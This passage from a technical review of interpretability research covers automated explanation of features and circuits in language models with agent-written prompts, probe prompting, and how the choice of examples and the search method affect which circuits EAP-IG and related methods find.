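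The stability below 0.7 is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.7, the name keeps about 0.26 and a random token gets about 0.61. If the random token differs between prompts while the name keeps its share, a careful reader could still recover the pattern. A reader who already knew the answer would recover it more easily, and the test can't distinguish between these two readers.

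Published explanations are also an imperfect standard for judging an agent's conclusions. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent by its agreement with the literature would count its doubt about the label as an error.

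They propose a partial alternative that doesn't require a published answer for comparison. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups scored −0.28. This tests how sensibly the agent groups heads, but doesn't check its descriptions of them.

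A language model asked to write contrastive pairs can also reproduce published ones. For indirect-object prompts, it can repeat the sentence about Mary and John and a corrupted version with three unrelated names, because both appear in well-known papers. These pairs would pass every check, but they wouldn't show that the model understands why the corrupted version must remove the repeated name. A fairer test would use a behaviour that has no published pairs and involves a property that is easy to change by accident.

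Memory could also explain why the language-model labels in the 2025 study succeeded, since published work describes which tokens matter in two of its three tasks. However, when Claude had no information about the target model, it put "Jason and Crystal" in one span, which it probably would not have done if it had been recalling the published roles.

### Prompts that test an explanation

Agents can also write prompts to test explanations of the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. The agent writes some prompts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and others that shouldn't. The prompts can differ in length because the test doesn't involve copying activations between runs.

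*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a system that designs its own contrasts to explain features in Google's Gemma-2 models. It starts with an explanation based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. It then writes 12 prompts that fit the explanation and 12 matched controls that don't, including borderline cases and adversarial prompts. After running the prompts, it revises the explanation and repeats the process. It ranks competing explanations by seven measures, including how well a language model can use each one to predict which texts activate the feature.

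One feature had the initial explanation "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". It missed that the texts were in informal French, which all four revisions identified. Pairing a French sentence about fixing a printer with its English translation changes the language but keeps the topic. All four revisions also kept the reference to technology, and a French sentence about cooking would help to show whether that reference belongs in the explanation.

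Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence of improvement, because each original is ranked against up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first more often than expected by chance.

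A more direct test used individual neurons in a small model trained on Python code. The system explained 14 neurons and predicted their responses to new prompts with 75% accuracy on average. It was right every time for a neuron that responds to error-handling code, but only 69% of the time for one that responds to class definitions. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that language models write weaker tests for abstract and context-dependent features, which are also the hardest for people to check.

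InterpAgent can also look for features worth explaining, but a person has to provide groups of prompts with labels, such as Spanish and English. The system then finds features that respond more to one group than to the others. The choice of groups limits what it can find. In the Python model, earlier researchers had identified four neurons by hand that help close quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, and the prompts had put these in separate groups, so the neuron didn't stand out in either. A group containing both kinds might have revealed it.

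### Varying the context around a concept

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) introduces probe prompting, which generates a set of related prompts instead of positive and negative ones. It starts from an attribution graph, a map of the features that contributed to a model's next token on one prompt. A graph can contain hundreds of features, and an experienced researcher may need two hours to interpret it.

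For a prompt that leads from Dallas to Austin, a language model proposes relevant concepts, such as "Texas" and "capital". It then writes 5 to 10 probe prompts that keep the sentence structure and vary the content, for example by asking about California. The system records where each feature responds most strongly in every probe, and fixed rules sort the features into three main kinds:

- Semantic features respond to a particular word or concept, such as "Texas".
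- Relationship features respond across a phrase, such as the one linking a state to its capital.
- "Say X" features respond at a word such as "is", just before the answer, and push the model towards a particular output.

Birardi tested the method on five prompts with Gemma-2-2B. The simplified graphs explained 83% of the influence entering their nodes, compared with 90% in the full graphs. The share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passed through the selected features fell from 70% to 54%. Both figures depend on which features the graph keeps, so they don't measure whether the groups make sense.

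Birardi checked how often features in a group peaked on the same token. On one prompt, groups formed by the rules scored 0.425, compared with 0.183 for groups formed by activation similarity. However, the rules use peak tokens to form groups, which gives them an advantage on this measure.

One test replaced Dallas with Oakland, which changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Of 39 features, 25 also worked for the new prompt. These were in layer 6 on average, while the rest averaged layer 16. This fits the idea that early layers represent general relations and later ones prepare a particular answer, but the result comes from a single pair of prompts.

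A fixed sentence structure makes the probes comparable, but it also repeats words such as "is" in every probe. A feature that responds to "is" in any sentence could be mistaken for one that prepares the name of a capital. Birardi acknowledges the risk of such coincidences and relies on varied probes to reduce it. A probe such as "The weather in Texas is" would be a useful control because it keeps the word and removes the need for a capital. The method also doesn't switch features off to see whether the answer changes, so its evidence is only correlational.

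Probe prompting relies more on a person than InterpAgent does. Someone chooses the original prompt and answer, decides how many features to keep, and rejects probes that are malformed or repeat one another. The sorting rules came from several days of printing out activations and annotating them by hand, and Birardi tuned the rules on some of the same prompts used for the evaluation. The rules are also specific to English. On a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the system produced no valid groups, and it remained unreliable outside English even after Birardi added French probes and adjusted the word lists by hand.

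## How the choice of examples decides which circuit is found

A circuit search averages its scores over hundreds of contrastive pairs, so the result depends on which pairs are included as well as on how well each one is made. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how much the choice of examples matters. They generated all their pairs with programs, with equal token counts and known answers, so the problems they found can't come from a language model's editing errors.

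They used four tasks, each with its own rule for the corrupted prompt:

| Task | Clean prompt | Answer | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | A third name replaces the second "John" |
| Entity binding | A list, such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C", and then "Box D contains the" | medicine | The question is about a box that isn't in the list |
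| Arithmetic | 10 + 50 = | 60 | Another sum, such as 27 + 13 = |
| Sequence completion | Five names, twice in full and then without the last one | The missing name | New names break the repetition |

### One circuit for two tasks

For each pair of tasks, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from one task, 600 from the other, and 600 drawn equally from both. They kept 5% of the edges each time and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts per task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these results for arithmetic and entity binding:

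| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, which suggests that Llama handles sums and boxes differently. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

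This can happen because the search averages each edge's score over all the prompts. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 on sum prompts and 0 on box prompts, while another scores 0 on sum prompts and 0.6 on box prompts. Over an even mixture, they average 0.4 and 0.3. If most other edges average less than 0.1, the search keeps both, even though no prompt needed both.

The edges of the real mixed circuit fit this account. Of these, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and just 2% were in neither.

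The dataset doesn't need an equal mix of prompts from each task. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on sequence completion scores −0.47 on indirect-object prompts. When indirect-object prompts made up 30% of the dataset, the search found a circuit that explained them 88% as well as a circuit dedicated to them. At 40%, the search found one that explained them just as well as the dedicated circuit.

High faithfulness shows that the retained edges are enough to reproduce the behaviour on the test prompts. A circuit containing two mechanisms can meet that standard, so high faithfulness doesn't prove that a task has a single mechanism. Mixing tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that is faithful on both, though. With plain EAP, the circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding.

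In an arithmetic pair, the corrupted prompt changes both numbers, while in an entity-binding pair it changes only the question. Some of the difference between the two circuits may therefore come from these contrasts rather than from how Llama does the tasks.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Researchers are much more likely to mix prompts that look like the same task than to put arithmetic and entity binding in one dataset by accident. To look for prompts that seem alike but that the model handles differently, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks: 17 for entity binding, seven for indirect objects, five for arithmetic and three for sequence completion. Some variants are more complex, with three people instead of two or a longer list of boxes. Others change the word order, the position of the answer or the vocabulary.

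They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others that differed in only one of these ways. For a circuit $C_i$ from variant $i$, the shortfall on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on the test prompts $D$. Both terms use the same prompts, so a variant on which every circuit scores poorly doesn't by itself produce a shortfall.

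A small shortfall could still be due to which 200 prompts happened to be in the test set. Rai and colleagues therefore estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples with replacement from its test set, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points and the highest was 21.9, not counting one comparison they excluded because its floor was about 122 points.

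That left 136 comparisons:

| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do | 3 | 26 | 14 | 43 |
| Only one does | 6 | 37 | 43 | 86 |
| Neither does | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

These totals mostly describe entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the comparisons. In all nine comparisons for sequence completion, the circuits transferred in both directions, so changing the prompts doesn't always change the circuit.

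The largest failures include one in which only the position of the answer changes. Qwen read a list of eight objects in eight boxes and had to say what was in one of them. On questions about the eighth object, the circuit found on such questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results put that score at 0.80.)

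The first-object circuit still scored 0.68 on questions about the seventh object, so most of the drop in score came at the last position. A dataset with no questions about the last object would not have shown this drop.

### Reading a failed transfer

When only one circuit transfers, Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, or that the two may partly overlap. One search may also have found a better circuit. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on prompts that mention the giver first scored 0.85 on passive prompts, while the passive prompts' own circuit scored only 0.52. On the giver-first prompts, the passive circuit scored 0.72 and the giver-first circuit scored 0.85. This counts as one-way transfer, but it may only mean that the passive prompts produced a poor circuit.

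Circuit size can produce a similar imbalance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, five Pythia models copied sequences of common or rare words. In the largest model, circuits found using rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found using more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The rarer words produced larger circuits, which contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. On a second task, where rarer words didn't consistently produce larger circuits, the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing circuit size at 5% of edges, but circuits of the same size aren't necessarily equally good.

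The paper treats the seven comparisons in which neither circuit transferred as its strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, but some of these are weaker than others. For questions about the third object, Qwen's own circuit scored 1.08 and the eighth-object circuit scored 0.96. The test counts this difference as a failure to transfer, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. In another comparison, one of the two shortfalls was 5.9 points, just above the noise floor of 5.3.

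The most consistent failure was between indirect-object prompts with names and prompts with letters. In all three models, the circuit found with each set failed on the other. In GPT-2 small, the letter circuit scored 0.83 on the letter prompts, while the name circuit scored 0.56. On the name prompts, the name circuit scored 0.73 and the letter circuit 0.60.

But the letter prompts change more than the names. One example starts "When Person X and Person Y went to the store" and ends "Person X gave a drink to Person". The word "Person" now occurs four times, and the model answers after "Person" instead of "to". A comparison between variants can be confounded in the same way as a contrastive pair.

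### How much a circuit changes between samples

The noise floor is measured by varying the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so it doesn't show how much the circuit would change if the search used a different sample of prompts. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's data into halves and searched each half, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.58 (58% of the edges in either circuit were in both). The median overlap between variants was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did. Much of the difference between any two of these circuits could therefore come from sampling.

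*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured this variation more widely, on three tasks and three models. The researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. The average overlap after paraphrasing the prompts was higher, 0.799, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

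An edge's effect varies between prompts even when it is measured exactly. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the effect typically varied by about half its average size. With EAP, which estimates the effect, the variation was often larger than the average, so the estimate added noise.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to reduce that noise. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by an average slope, which can mislead if the activation changes mainly where the slope is small. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step:

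$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ of $K$ steps, $x^k$ is the input at that point and $M$ is the task metric. Suppose an activation rises by 0.1 in a step where the slope is 10, then by 0.9 in a step where the slope is 0. Its EAP-IG score is 1.0 × 5 = 5, while its CEAP score is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

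Even with a better score, when Wu and colleagues searched for circuits on individual subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. They argue that researchers may never find a complete circuit for such a task because the possible templates are endless. In one case, an intervention based on one prompt's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular verbs on another prompt.

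An extreme result does not always indicate a different mechanism, because faithfulness, like the patching score, is unstable when the full model's output barely changes between the two prompts. If the full model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found that the distance from perfect faithfulness rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 with a larger circuit. They regard such jumps as mostly harmless.

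### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. The copying experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* produced 75 circuits, and those found using words of similar frequency overlapped more than the others, though only by 0.01 to 0.03. This difference was statistically reliable in every model, so it could have been mistaken for evidence that the models treat rare and common words differently.

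The researchers then took edges that the search had selected for only one frequency group, added them to a core of edges common to all groups, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other groups was 81% to 97% as large as on the group the edges came from. If the edges selected for rare words had been specialized for those words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to use a memorised answer. Direct tests confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the same analysis detected the difference. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing.

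Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately produced a more extreme case. After finding one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each produced the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can have many valid circuits for one task. However, their search was for any set of edges that can do the task, so it may also find routes that the full model rarely uses.

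The search method and the size of the parts also affect how different two circuits look. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks. When the circuits were made of attention heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but EAP-IG's and another method's circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Switching off a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by just 0.7 points more than switching off another task's. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but on a typical task only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples.

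These findings favour transfer tests over comparisons of edges. If a circuit works on another set of prompts, different edges are weak evidence of a different mechanism. If it fails, the mechanism may be different, or the search may have found a poor circuit. Repeating the search on new samples would help distinguish the two.

### A circuit for every prompt

Another approach averages only after the search. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt that a model answered correctly. Its method, ACC++, starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head involved, it identifies the earlier signals that made the head attend to a particular token, then traces those signals back in turn. It needs one run of the model per prompt and no corrupted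 prompts.

The dataset had 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by how many of their connections and signals they shared. The groups depended on the model:

- In GPT-2 small, prompts separated mainly by whether the giver or the recipient came first.
- In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they separated mainly by wording.
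- In Gemma-2 2B, neither property separated them cleanly.

A researcher who split the dataset by name order would therefore do well with GPT-2 small but miss the main division in Pythia, and no one could have predicted this from the prompts alone.

For each group, Franco and colleagues chose a representative circuit, the one most similar on average to the rest of the group. This avoids having to interpret 3,000 circuits one at a time. But they didn't test whether one group's circuit works on another group's prompts, so some differences between the groups could be like those between common and rare words.

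Rai and colleagues tested the circuit found with each name order on prompts with the other order in GPT-2 small. On giver-first prompts, the recipient-first circuit scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on giver-first prompts. On recipient-first prompts, the giver-first circuit scored 0.55, compared with 0.59 for the recipient-first circuit. Name order does matter in that model, but only the recipient-first circuit transfers poorly.

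### Grouping examples before the search

Rai and colleagues propose putting examples into groups before averaging, then running an ordinary search on each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Calculate an EAP-IG score for every edge on each example separately.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
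3. Compress each example's list of edges to 20 numbers.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar numbers.
5. Search for a circuit in each group.

The method sorted mixtures of different tasks without task labels, and in all three models every group it formed contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2, a mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts formed seven groups. The sequence circuits scored near zero on almost all the indirect-object prompts, and vice versa. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks.

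Results within a task were less clear. In the seven comparisons where neither circuit had transferred, all the indirect-object examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding ones ended up in groups dominated by one variant. Random grouping would give 50%. But the resulting circuits were clearly divided in only four of the seven cases, compared with two for random groups. Where at least one circuit had transferred, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

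The groups can also reflect a difference in attribution scores that doesn't stop one circuit from explaining all the prompts. In Llama, the sequence prompts with the simplest pattern formed their own group almost perfectly, even though the circuits for all three sequence variants had transferred to one another.

This is why Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses. The method assumes that EAP-IG scores reflect the mechanism on a single example, where the scores are noisiest. The groups also depend on the clustering algorithm and on how many groups it may form. On datasets with two or three variants, the automatic rule typically chose ten groups, so the researchers supplied the number of variants for the tests within a task. Someone still has to read the examples in each group to work out what they have in common, and then test that explanation on new prompts.

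### Deciding what counts as one task

Rai and colleagues designed each variant by hand, but a language model could make this kind of study much easier by suggesting dozens more, such as new word orders, longer lists or extra sentences. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object looked adequate until it was tested on questions about the last one. A generator that covered every position would have exposed this problem even if no one had suspected it.

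More varied prompts also require more decisions about which ones belong to the same task. One variant changes the indirect-object prompt to "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given drink by". The right answer is still "Mary". Rai and colleagues describe the giver and the recipient as unchanged, but Mary is now the giver, so the answer is no longer an indirect object. The prompt belongs if the task is to name the person who hasn't been repeated, but not if it is to name the recipient.

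Another variant adds that Mary was on the phone before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the model can't find the answer by discarding the repeated name. GPT-2 small's accuracy falls from about 99% to 68%. If a circuit for the original prompts failed here, that might only show that the new prompt requires a different method.

Researchers can group examples by how similar their circuits are, but they still have to choose how much similarity to require, and that choice affects which groups they find. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. He ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by importance on each subtask and linked subtasks whose rankings were similar enough. When he required a correlation of 0.4, all 64 formed one family. At 0.6 there were about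 five families, including one for numbers of equal length, and near 1 every subtask was its own family. The families at 0.6 seem meaningful, because the model's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number came second instead of first.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would group prompts by how the model processes them rather than by a person's idea of the task. It would also make the task depend on the search method, circuit size and corrupted prompts, since each can change which circuit is found.

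In the entity-binding experiments, the two prompts in each pair have the same list of boxes and differ only in the box named in the question. Because the list comes before the edit, every activation within it is identical in both prompts and scores zero. The search can therefore find how the model uses the question to look something up, but not how it connects each object to its box while reading the list. To study that, a researcher could swap "medicine" and "rose" in the list and leave the question unchanged. A generator could write thousands of well-formed pairs of either kind, so the researcher still has to decide which process to study.
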